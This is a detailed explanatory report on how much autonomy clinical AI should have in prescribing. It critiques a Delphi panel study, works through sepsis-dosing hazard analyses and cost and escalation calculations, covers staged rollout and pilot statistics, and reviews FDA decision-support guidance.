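Bienefeld and colleagues also interviewed 61 intensive care clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses) for 60 to 90 minutes each. According to the methods section, these clinicians did not vote in the Delphi rounds, though the article's abstract could give the impression that they did. *Human-AI Teaming in Intensive Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2023), the version first submitted, described the work as a Delphi study "among data scientists", and its abstract did not mention the interviews. The percentages therefore reflect the views of people who build such systems, and there are no matching figures for those who would use them.

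The clinicians mostly agreed with the data scientists about prescribing. They wanted AI to warn them about drug interactions and drugs a particular patient can't tolerate, and one resident physician said people make more mistakes than machines at such tasks. But the same physician thought letting the software start a treatment directly would be too dangerous. A nurse suggested using AI to predict whether a treatment would help a patient in the long run, which ethics boards now decide with little idea of the outcome.

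They would welcome full automation of monitoring only if the system were so reliable that they could stop checking it, a condition that the data scientists' vote does not capture. One nurse said that with existing systems, staff still have to do the monitoring themselves, which doubles the work and leaves less time for the patient. A partly reliable monitor may therefore be worse than none, even if it detects some problems that nurses miss.

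The clinicians and data scientists differed most over diagnosis. All the clinicians wanted AI's help as long as they kept the final decision. None worried about losing status, although some data scientists had worried that they would. The clinicians didn't mention biased algorithms either, but they were afraid that software would treat every patient by the same standard. One nurse observed that one patient feels well at a blood pressure that leaves another flat on the floor.

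These interviews help explain why clinicians want control, but for most of the views it describes, the article doesn't report how many interviewees held them. One researcher coded the transcripts, and someone else might have grouped the answers differently. If the same 61 people had voted on a few precise prescribing cases, the results would have been easier to compare with the panel's vote.

### A flowchart for choosing a level

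From the survey, the interviews and earlier research on people and machines, Bienefeld and colleagues drew up a flowchart for hospital managers and policymakers. It comes down to three recommendations:

| How reliable is the AI? | Other conditions | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | There are no ethical or social concerns | 4 |
| Not yet highly reliable | Clinicians can interpret its results, or someone other than the clinician is accountable | 2 or 3 |
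| Not reliable | Clinicians can't interpret its results but remain accountable | 1, or no AI |

The reasoning is that clinicians should not have to answer for a system they can't control. If they can't understand its results, or have lost the skill to judge them, their approval is a formality. Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that very reliable software may then be safer unsupervised than supervised in name only. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which clinicians made accurate software's results worse by rejecting correct advice.

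It also means that the flowchart can contradict the panel. The experts said that people are always needed in prescribing, and 92% of them had no ethical objection to AI that assists with it. If prescribing software became nearly perfect and the answer to the ethical question stayed the same, the flowchart would recommend level 4. The experts might reply that they objected only to AI acting alone, but then the flowchart would need a separate ethical question for each level.

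"Nearly perfect" is also vague. In their summary of the findings, Bienefeld and colleagues explain it as "human-level or above", which is a much lower standard. If clinicians make a serious error in one prescription in 100, software with the same error rate would be at human level, but few people would call it nearly perfect.

The flowchart doesn't account for the fact that the same error rate is more serious for some drugs than others. If one dose in 1,000 is wrong, an insulin loop makes about two correctable mistakes a week, while chemotherapy has one irreversible mistake in every 1,000 cycles.

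The condition about accountability is the flowchart's weakest part. If dosing software is wrong in 5% of cases and nobody can tell how it reaches its results, the flowchart recommends level 1 or no AI when the clinician is accountable, but level 2 or 3 when the manufacturer accepts liability. Transferring liability doesn't initially change the errors the patient faces, although it is fairer to the clinician and may push the manufacturer to improve the software.

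### Eleven votes or nineteen?

Bienefeld and colleagues report that 19 experts took part and that none dropped out, but their percentages for the levels match a panel of 11. Seven, eight and nine votes out of 11 give the reported 63.6%, 72.7% and 81.8%, while no whole number of votes out of 19 gives any of these figures. The article also reports 90.1%, although ten votes out of 11 would be 90.9%. This is probably a slip, since the article gives the one remaining expert as 9.1%. It also says that agreement on analysing data rose from 81.8% to 100% when two experts changed their answers, which is the increase two votes would produce in a panel of 11.

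The percentages on whether AI should be used don't fit a panel of 11 either. The article describes 92% as all but one expert, which implies 12 or 13 voters, while a 53% to 47% split fits 15, 17 or 19. It quotes 13 experts, identified by number, so more than 11 contributed. Some may have skipped questions, but the article does not explain the difference.

If 11 people voted on the levels, monitoring went from seven votes to eight in the third round, and that one changed vote produced the study's only consensus for full automation. The researchers then stopped, though a fourth round could have confirmed or reversed the result.

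The prescribing result is stronger, with ten of 11 votes, but it also depends on what the other eight experts thought. Support for level 2 would be 95% if all eight agreed and 53% if none did, and at least four would have to agree to keep it above 70%. For monitoring, support could range from 42% to 84%. The researchers could settle this by publishing the number of votes for each level in each round.

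The article also gives no date for the survey. The journal received the manuscript on 20 June 2023, so the experts must have answered before then, possibly before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. They were judging what AI could feasibly do, and that judgement becomes outdated faster than a view about who should be accountable. Bienefeld and colleagues expect such assessments to change and recommend surveying panels regularly.

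### What other panels have rated

Most panels on decision support have rated errors or desirable features, not how independently software should act. In *An e-Delphi study to obtain expert consensus on the level of risk*, experts scored 178 scenarios involving prescribing mistakes that electronic systems could prevent. They rated how likely each mistake was, how likely it was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Of the 24 experts who agreed to take part, 15 completed the first round and 13 the second. They agreed on the risk of 136 scenarios (76%) and rated 131 of these as high or extreme risk. The largest group, 37 scenarios, involved prescribing a drug to a patient whose illness makes it dangerous.

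The researchers wanted the scenarios for a tool that tests the safety of prescribing systems. A list of serious mistakes is useful for that, but less so for deciding which mistakes should trigger an alert first, because 96% of the agreed scenarios fell into the top two categories. A hospital may learn more from the 42 scenarios on which the experts could not agree, since its own clinicians will probably disagree about them too.

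Shawahna's panel of 76 clinicians and IT specialists agreed even more readily, accepting 110 of the 122 items for electronic records. Experts agree easily when they can call every feature important without giving up another. A list of 110 features is little help to a hospital with money for 20, so Shawahna also had to rank them. Shawahna concludes that further research must establish whether following the list would make patients safer.

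*Implementation of artificial intelligence-based decision support systems for antibiotic prescribing in hospitals* (2025) reports a survey of a German expert panel, held between July and October 2024. Of the 511 people invited, 77 completed the first round and 36 the second. The panel agreed on the importance of 34 factors, including good data, clear legal rules and training for users. It did not agree on whether hospitals need financial incentives, or on whether experienced clinicians are more sceptical of such systems.

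One item that won strong agreement was that human expertise should accompany the software's recommendations, meaning that "qualified people validate the results". This is close to the question of approval, but the item's heading is "Knowledge and understanding of how AI-based systems work", which is a different subject. An expert who thought that doctors should understand the software but need not check every result would have had trouble answering. The item also doesn't specify whether validation must happen before the patient receives the antibiotic.

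The panel strongly agreed that the software should give precise recommendations and direct instructions. It agreed only weakly that recommendations should suit individual patients, and one participant feared that truly individual advice would make the system too complicated. This preference is understandable on a busy ward, but it is likely to cause automation bias, because a precise instruction that ignores something unusual about the patient can look more trustworthy than a vague one.

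In this study, the choice of threshold affected which factors reached consensus. The researchers accepted three grades of consensus (high, moderate and low), and an item reached the lowest if more than 50% of experts chose the same answer or more than 60% chose one of the two answers on the same side. In the second round, 21 of the 36 experts (58.3%) agreed or rather agreed that financial incentives are essential. One more vote would have raised this to 61.1%, and the study would have reported consensus on 35 factors instead of 34. With a single threshold of 70%, some of the 34 factors with weaker agreement might not have qualified.

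Newer panels that vote on how independently software should prescribe are hard to find, although some may exist. *Artificial intelligence in critical care medicine* describes an expert consensus on principles for adopting AI, such as involving clinicians alongside regulators. A hospital can't use principles of this kind to determine whether a doctor has to approve a prescription renewal.

Recent interviews suggest what a new panel might raise. *Bridging perspectives* (Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki, 2026) reports interviews with four doctors and five AI experts in Finland in late 2024. Both groups emphasised transparency most, as a way to build trust, and both saw responsibility and redefining people's roles as important. The study also found misunderstandings between the groups and too little training. Nine participants are too few to show how common these views are.

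Members of the public in *Cautious optimism* wanted the amount of oversight to depend on the risk. One thought a person should always be involved in critical fields such as healthcare, another thought software could make some single decisions without oversight, and a third asked whether the point of having the system wasn't for it to act without a human.

A new panel would also need different questions. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* considers AI that carries out several steps on its own. To oversee it, clinicians may need to know what it has done, what it will do next and when it will stop or call for help. Nearly everyone on any panel would probably agree that a human should be in charge. A more useful question, because panelists would disagree about it, is whether a pharmacist must see a renewal before the software sends it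 to the pharmacy.

### How agreement can mislead

Feedback between rounds is meant to spread information, but it also shows panellists when they are in the minority, which Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge can pressure outliers to conform. In their survey, support for the leading level never fell between rounds for any task. Assuming 11 people voted, five votes moved towards the majority overall. One of those, on analysing data, came from an expert who had reinterpreted what counts as human assistance, so it hardly reflects a new view of what AI can do.

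Asking experts for their reasons helps show whether they have learned something or only given in. "I had not considered kidney function" probably reflects learning, but an expert who writes "I agree with the others" may simply be conforming. Organisers could test this by showing half the panel only the reasons and the other half both the reasons and the vote totals. If many more people switched in the second group, the difference would be due to the totals. Anonymity does not remove the pressure to conform, and some critics argue that it also makes people answer hastily because they never have to defend their opinions in person.

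The choice of experts can affect a panel's conclusions more than anything that happens in the rounds. The clinicians whom Bienefeld and colleagues interviewed all supported AI in diagnosis, provided they kept the final say, whereas the data scientists were almost evenly split. In the German survey, 76.2% of clinical staff but only 35.7% of researchers fully agreed that recommendations should be complete, with details such as dose and duration. Because clinical staff made up most of the panel, about 69% of all participants fully agreed; with equal numbers of each group, about 56% would have.

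Panelists who are expert in one part of the problem may not be expert in the rest. Most of the 36 Germans who finished the survey knew a great deal about antibiotics, but only six rated their knowledge of AI-based decision support as high or very high. The intensive care panel had the opposite weakness. A panel on automatic renewals would need people who understand the software, the drug and how patients actually take it, and should probably include some patients.

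Even a well-chosen panel can be wrong about facts. Doctors once widely accepted certain drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, but trials later found that these drugs increased deaths. A Delphi study done before the trials would probably have found strong agreement in favour of the drugs, and another round would not have revealed the danger.

Some evidence supports experts' collective judgement. Bienefeld and colleagues cite research in which Delphi groups did better than other group methods, and Fitch and colleagues report that ratings by RAND/UCLA panels agreed rather well with models of cost-effectiveness. But the comparison of group methods used an estimation task with answers that researchers could check, and they cannot look up the correct level of automation for prescribing in the same way. A panel is better placed to judge which errors would be worst, or what risk would be acceptable in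 return for faster treatment, than to guess how often software will make those errors. Researchers have to measure that frequency by running the software on real cases.

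## How a level is chosen for a particular decision

Once a hospital has asked a panel which errors would be worst and tested how often the software makes them, it can use a procedure from safety engineering to turn the answers into a decision about one drug and one group of patients. The team defines the decision narrowly, lists what could go wrong, and rates how severe and how likely each hazard is. It asks whether anyone would notice an error in time to reverse it, and compares the software with current care. Then it sets the level of automation and decides which patients to exclude and which cases the software must escalate. Researchers have published worked examples of most of these steps for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

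### Defining the decision and listing the hazards

Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician, a research system from 2018, recommends doses of both. It learned from past intensive care records by reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the choices that earn the highest score, here for survival. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) analysed a similar model that chooses one of five dose ranges for fluids and one of five for vasopressors.

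"Treating sepsis" is too broad a task to analyse, so each step was written out. A doctor enters a dose, then sees the model's dose and makes the final decision. A nurse then gives the drug. A hospital would also have to specify which patients qualify, how recent their measurements must be and how much a dose may change at a time.

Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then searched for hazards using guide words, a technique from the chemical industry. At each step they considered whether an action could be omitted, unintended, too early, too late or in the wrong form. For vasopressors they found six hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change from one dose to the next. They left out "too early" because researchers are still studying whether earlier treatment helps.

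A sudden change can make blood pressure fall or rise sharply, and may cause a stroke. The team traced it to 19 possible causes, including a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error and another patient's test results. Only five were in the model's design and training, so testing the model alone would miss most of them. One cause was a doctor accepting a sudden change because of automation bias. Removing the doctor's decision would prevent that mistake, but every sudden change the model recommended would go straight to the patient.

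The analysis also found a problem that an average performance score could miss. Doctors had made at least one very large change in vasopressor dose, roughly from nothing to the top range or back, for 3% of the 2,160 test patients. The original model would have done so for 35%. Jia and colleagues gave the model information about the previous dose and penalised large jumps during training, which cut the figure to 8%. They accept this as close to doctors' practice, but it is nearly three times the doctors' rate. Their requirement contained no numerical limit, and a hospital should set one before it sees the result.

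Engineers can find other hazards by examining which data a model relies on. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) describes a simulated example in which a sepsis warning model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to breathing rate and lactate, a sign of poor blood supply. In the example, the team adds this to its hazard log, a list of hazards with their causes and controls, because the model might miss patients whose sepsis looks unusual.

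### Severity, likelihood and the chance to correct an error

Once the team has its list, it can rate each hazard on a grid. This one comes from a safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
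| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

One patient's death is "major", and the deaths of several patients are "catastrophic". A severe injury to one patient who should recover soon is "considerable". A risk of 1 needs no further action, and a risk of 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it outweighs the benefit. The hospital may accept a risk of 3 only when reducing it further is impractical, and must reduce a risk of 4 or 5.

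The grid defines likelihood in words such as "possible", which can hide a large difference in scale. Suppose an automated renewal kills one patient in 20,000. For a single renewal that seems a very low likelihood, which gives a risk of 2. A service that issues 200,000 renewals a year should expect ten deaths, so at least one is almost certain, and the risk becomes 5. The team has to specify whether it is rating one order or a year of orders. (The current versions of the NHS standards that require such analyses date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* concedes that they do not adequately address the risks of AI, and a consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026.)

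Two equally severe errors may still justify different levels of automation if staff can correct one of them. The body clears half of a dose of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a nurse who sees the blood pressure rising too far can reverse the effect by turning down the pump, though a very large dose may do harm first. But if software wrongly renews a blood pressure tablet, the patient may take it for three months before anyone checks.

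The simple grid that You and Zhou propose for home medication software allows a routine action with severe consequences to go ahead if the user can immediately undo it, but requires confirmation for a rare action with severe consequences. An undo button helps only if someone notices the mistake, so a hospital should also ask who would see it, on what screen and how soon.

Doctors may recognise more bad advice than the research on automation bias suggests. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for six complex written cases. Those who saw a single AI recommendation made far better decisions than they would have made by always following it. Removing the doctor would therefore make decisions much worse in cases like these. The result is weaker evidence about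 routine cases, in which the software is more often right and doctors have less to add.

### Comparing the software with current care

A system's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the hospital's clinicians make the same error. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous choices the AI Clinician could make and counted how often doctors had made them in intensive care records.

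| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% of 29,089 decisions |
| High blood pressure | Highest dose of vasopressor | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Low blood pressure and probably too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| Normal blood pressure and probably too much fluid | Highest dose of fluid | 37.4% of 9,409 |

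Across all 984,269 decisions in the data, clinicians made one of these four choices 2.2% of the time and the AI Clinician 2.0%. After the researchers retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for each choice, its rate fell to 1.9%, which is 12% lower than the clinicians' rate, or about one fewer such choice in every 385 decisions.

The result is weak evidence that the software is safer than a doctor. The researchers penalised the software in training for the same choices they later counted, and they counted them in the training data. The result does not cover other hazards, such as giving a large amount of fluid to someone with heart failure. Not all the clinicians' choices were mistakes, either. They may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some patients were at the end of life. The researchers did not measure whether patients would have done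 better on the software's doses, and they call their approach "necessary but not sufficient".

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), written by the creators of the AI Clinician, describes the system as "nowhere near ready" to dose patients in a closed loop. A May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes decision support as appropriate in sepsis but calls for stronger evidence before software acts unsupervised. The studies so far support letting the software recommend a dose while a doctor makes the decision. For a simpler task, more automation could be the better choice, especially if patients currently wait days for a decision or get none.

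### A rule for dropping prior review

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, describe a general way to choose between a person and a machine. For each of them, the designer estimates how often they would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, multiplies by the cost of each mistake, and allows for how common failures are. Applied to prescribing, the same reasoning gives a rule for when a clinician can stop approving orders in advance. Drop prior review only if:

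added error rate × harm of an error < cost of review + harm of delay

All the quantities are averages per order, in the same units. Suppose dropping review adds one error per 100 orders and avoids a loss of 10 units per order from clinician time and delay. If an error causes a loss of 200 units, dropping review adds a loss of 0.01 × 200, or 2 units per order, and avoids 10, so the rule favours automation. If an error causes a loss of 5,000 units, dropping review adds 50 units per order and avoids 10, so the clinician should keep reviewing orders. The two options are equal when an error causes a loss of 1,000 units.

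The added error rate is the error rate without review minus the error rate with it. It can be negative, because clinicians can introduce errors by rejecting correct advice. But a clinician may add many trivial errors while preventing a few deadly ones, so the hospital should calculate the harm from each kind of error separately and add up the results.

Automation can also make a group of patients worse off even when it is better on average. Suppose that in 1,000 orders, all ten added errors would fall on 50 patients who also take a diuretic. Their added error rate is 20%, so even at 200 units per error, dropping review loses an average of 40 units for each of them and saves only 10. The other 950 patients have no added errors. The hospital can exclude patients on diuretics and automate the rest if the software has a reliable list of each patient's medications.

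The rule doesn't account for who bears the harm. A patient suffers the overdose, while the clinic or the software company saves the cost of review and other patients get faster treatment. A company that sets the units itself has a reason to count delay heavily and injury lightly, so clinicians and patients without a stake in the product should help set them.

People may also disagree in good faith about how to compare different harms. Kappen and colleagues ask how to weigh a day of nausea and vomiting after surgery against a fatal heart rhythm caused by the drug that prevents it, even if the risk is one in 100,000. If the drug spares one patient in five a day of nausea, treating 100,000 people prevents 20,000 such days and causes one death. Some patients would accept that risk and others would not, and better data on either figure would not settle the disagreement. A hospital can use the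 rule to see how much a conclusion depends on such a judgement, for example by repeating the calculation with a death valued ten times as highly.

Software errors also tend to cluster. A tired doctor may prescribe the wrong dose for three patients in an evening, while a faulty update could prescribe the wrong dose for every patient until someone notices. The average harm per order may be the same, but a hospital could find it much harder to treat 100 overdoses in one night than 100 spread over a year. The hospital can limit the damage by capping how many orders the software may issue before a person checks some of them.

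### How cautious escalation should be

A hospital can review only some orders by having the software escalate the doubtful ones. This requires a threshold for escalation, and a more cautious threshold catches more dangerous orders but also produces more needless referrals.

Suppose 1,000 patients request a renewal, and 20 of them have a problem that makes the drug dangerous. The software estimates each patient's risk and refers everyone above the threshold to a clinician. Each referral costs 10 units, and clinicians handle every referred case correctly. (These figures are invented.)

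| Risk needed for referral | Patients referred | Needless referrals | Dangers missed | Total cost if a missed danger costs 200 | Total cost if a missed danger costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers nobody | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| High | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2,300 | 50,300 |
| Medium | 114 | 98 | 4 | 1,940 | 21,140 |
| Low | 411 | 392 | 1 | 4,310 | 9,110 |
| Software refers everybody | 1,000 | 980 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

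The medium threshold is best for the milder danger and the low threshold for the more serious one. In general, a referral is worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds the burden of the referral divided by the harm of a miss. This gives 10 ÷ 200, or 5%, for the milder danger and 10 ÷ 5,000, or 0.2%, for the more serious one. The calculation works only if the software's estimates are accurate, meaning, for example, that about five in every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 5% are in danger.

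Ye and colleagues describe the risk-coverage curve, which shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate against the share of cases the software handles itself. With the medium threshold, the software handles 89% of the requests and makes an error in 0.45% of them. With the low threshold, it handles 59% and makes an error in 0.17%.

The table makes the low threshold look too good, because clinicians who receive 411 referrals, 392 of them needless, may stop reading them closely. If they overlook a quarter of the dangers referred to them, the total cost at 5,000 units per missed danger rises from 9,110 to about 32,900, which is worse than the medium threshold with attentive clinicians. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, also warn that false positives can overload human reviewers. They propose that a more capable model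 recheck the doubtful cases first, so that clinicians see only those that are high-risk or still unresolved. This should reduce the load, but if both models have the same blind spot, the second will dismiss a danger that a clinician might have recognised.

Some facts should trigger escalation whatever the estimated risk, because a model can assign a low risk to someone unlike any patient in its training data. For example, a patient who reports bleeding, lacks a required blood test or takes a drug that the software doesn't recognise should go to a clinician.

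### Giving software authority in stages

A hospital doesn't know most of the numbers in these calculations when it buys the software. Expanding the software's authority in stages lets the hospital collect them before it gives up each safeguard.

| Stage | Who decides | What the hospital can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Clinician, without seeing the software's output | What the software would do with real patients and real, incomplete data | How clinicians and patients would respond to it |
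| Prior review | Clinician approves each order | Which errors reviewers catch, and how long review takes | Which errors reviewers miss |
| Retrospective review of every order | Software | Which errors reach patients, and how quickly staff correct them | How common very rare harms are |
| Retrospective review of a sample | Software | Whether common errors are increasing | What happens in most of the unsampled cases |

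An NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* first ran its AI silently, with the findings hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. The team used the results to adjust the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using a silent stage to test software that selects drugs for atrial fibrillation, measuring missing data, delays, performance in different groups of patients and how often a patient falls outside what the model can support. It would also require a randomised trial before routine use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports that there is still no formal guidance on how to run a silent evaluation in healthcare.

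Silent running is less informative for treatment software than for software that reads X-rays. If the software would have given 100 mg and the doctor gave 200 mg, the hospital sees only what happened on 200 mg. The next day's blood test also reflects the doctor's dose, so the hospital can't see how the software would have followed up on its own. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that silent running in pathology can't directly show whether software saves time, and the same is true for treatment.

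When the hospital moves to retrospective review, clinicians have to check decisions soon enough to prevent harm. A clinician who reviews renewals within 24 hours can often stop an incorrect prescription before the patient collects the tablets, but that would be too late for a vasopressor, which acts within minutes.

Sampling saves more time but easily misses rare errors. Suppose software issues 10,000 orders a month, ten of them are wrong, and clinicians check a random 5%. They have only about a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten. A hospital can check more of the cases it considers risky, but it should also keep a random sample, because it may be wrong about which cases are risky.

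The hospital should decide in advance what would move the software up a stage or back down. Two general frameworks for AI at work, neither written for medicine, make it harder for software to gain authority than to lose it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) grants software authority separately for each skill. Moving up requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but the software moves down automatically when quality drops. *HAIF* (2026) suggests at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with no critical errors while the team is evaluating the software. After one critical error the software moves back immediately, and any team member can trigger the move without formal approval.

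Counting cycles works poorly for prescribing because a month with 20 orders provides far less evidence than a month with 2,000. The quick return to an earlier stage is worth copying, but it works only if the hospital keeps enough clinicians to resume reviewing prescriptions before they are issued. A clinic that has cut those posts may leave faulty software running because turning it off would mean issuing no prescriptions. A change of model or drug list should also send the software back a stage. Utah's pilots have their own stage rules.

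### What a small pilot can prove

Suppose software handles 100 orders and none causes serious harm. If the true rate of harm were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 100 orders, because 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.05. Statisticians therefore give 3% as the 95% upper bound. In general, after n cases without an event, the bound is about 3/n:

| Orders without serious harm | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
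|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

Even if a pilot of 250 orders causes no serious harm, the software might still seriously harm as many as one patient in 83. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot is too small to show that.

The number of cases a pilot needs follows from the cost rule, so one pilot size does not suit every drug. If dropping review saves 10 units per order and an error costs 5,000, the hospital can drop review only if the added error rate is below 0.2%. It would need about 1,500 orders without such an error to be reasonably confident of that. If an error costs 200 units, the limit is 5%, and 60 orders without one would be enough.

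These bounds assume that future patients resemble those in the pilot and that reviewers would recognise an error. They also depend on what the hospital counts. If doctors approve every order first, 500 orders without harm show that the software and doctors together are fairly safe. To measure the safety of the software alone, the hospital has to count the orders that doctors stopped or changed, and judge whether those orders would have caused harm.

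Pilots often report the rate at which a reviewer agrees with the software. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%, so the reviewer might disagree with as few as one order in 50 or as many as one in nine. If the pass mark were 95 out of 100, software with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time, and software with a true rate of 95% would fail about 38% of the time.

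Agreement with reviewers is also different from correctness. Suppose that five of 100 renewal requests are dangerous and the software approves all 100. Agreement is 95% if a careful reviewer refuses all five, but 99% if a careless reviewer refuses only one, even though the software made the same five errors. Showing reviewers the software's decision first can also raise agreement, because it makes them more likely to go along with it.

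Researchers sometimes use Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It would be zero for software that approves everything. But Ye and colleagues note that kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if one answer is much more common than the other, as approval is for renewals. The share of dangerous requests that the software caught, here none of five, is easier to interpret. If 5% of requests are dangerous, a pilot would need about 2,000 requests to include 100 dangerous ones, so a hospital may have to add test cases to measure this share well.

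The hospital needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the software's answer. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests a consensus of experts, additional tests or patients' later outcomes. For renewals, two clinicians could decide each case separately without seeing the software's decision, and a third could settle their disagreements. Both clinicians and the software might still approve a drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing if the record contains no recent blood test. The hospital would find that mistake only by giving blood tests to some of the patients whose renewals they had all approved.

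## What the law requires and who is liable

Even if a hospital calculates that software should issue some prescriptions on its own, the law may not allow it. American law limits automation mostly indirectly, through three sets of rules. Device law determines which software needs federal review, prescribing law determines who may issue a prescription, and liability law determines who pays when a prescription harms a patient.

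### The American exemption for decision support

The FDA regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, and developers often need its permission before they can sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, explains how the agency applies the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

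1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from a test or sensor.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

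The fourth condition matters most for the level of automation. The FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what data the software needs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and which patients' data they used. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data. For the patient with failing kidneys, a doctor would need to know whether the 100 mg dose depended on a weight recorded two years ago.

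The agency also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It reasons that clinicians who must act quickly lack time to consider other information, which increases automation bias. A doctor with 30 seconds to decide clearly can't read a clinical study, but experiments link time pressure to automation bias less consistently than the guidance implies.

The fourth condition concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, so software can still be exempt if a doctor has all the necessary information but never reads it. The guidance says only that developers may in some cases need to test whether their design works for users. The students in the Australian prescribing experiment followed most of the false alerts even though they could check them, so software could meet the fourth condition and still mislead many of its users.

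### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software could be exempt only if it offered a list of options (level 3 on the ten-level scale) rather than a single suggestion (level 4). According to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics argued that developers had to invent options even where guidelines clearly favoured one treatment.

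Under the FDA's revised guidance of 6 January 2026, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition. However, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a new act of Congress. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the updates as incremental.

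The FDA also now considers urgency under the fourth condition instead of the third, as two of its officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. It reissued the document on 29 January to remove leftover references to urgency. The new leniency applies only to the third condition, so it does not cover urgent recommendations. Software that tells a doctor whether to start a particular drug for a suspected stroke is still a device that the FDA intends to regulate.

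The phrase "only one option is clinically appropriate" is difficult to apply. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors often have two or three reasonable antibiotics to choose from, and the guidance does not explain how a developer should establish that there is only one.

For the patient with failing kidneys, a doctor could reasonably halve the dose or wait for another blood test. Because both choices are reasonable, software that showed only the halved dose would not qualify for the leniency. Software that listed both options with the halved dose first could be fully exempt, because the FDA accepts prioritised lists. A doctor who always takes the first suggestion would prescribe the same dose with either version.

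Language models fit these rules poorly. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the FDA's approach suits software with a narrow task and measurable performance. A single language model may interpret test results, set doses and counsel patients, which makes it more like a human practitioner. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on generative AI devices by 19 October, according to Medical Economics. The agency's discussion paper contains 26 questions, and the FDA also plans a new draft of its general policy on device software, according to the FDA Law Blog. Many companies rely on the current version of that policy to argue that their products need no review.

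### An alert, a recommended drug and an issued prescription

The FDA's examples include two programs for digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low. The first warns a professional about low potassium when someone orders digoxin, and it can be exempt. The second assesses whether patients have digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote for those at high risk. It is a device because it gives a specific treatment direction and the decision is urgent.

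The table applies the conditions to three kinds of prescribing software. The last column is an interpretation, because none of the guidance's examples issues a prescription.

| Condition | Warns a doctor about a drug interaction | Recommends one antibiotic to a doctor | Renews a prescription without a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met if it uses only symptoms and history | Met if it uses only pharmacy records and the patient's answers |
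| Ordinary medical information | Met | Met | Probably met |
| Supports a professional's judgement | Met | Not met, but the FDA does not intend to enforce this if only one drug is appropriate | Not met |
| Professional can review the basis | Met if the doctor can see the source and the relevant patient data | Met if the doctor also has time to check | Not met |
| Result | Exempt | A device, but with no enforcement if it meets the other conditions | Probably a device subject to FDA oversight |

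Software that fails these conditions is a device only if it also meets the general definition of one. ABC News reports that Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. That position is hard to reconcile with the guidance, which treats software as a device if it makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals. It is even harder to reconcile given the company's own claim, quoted in *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), that the system "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow".

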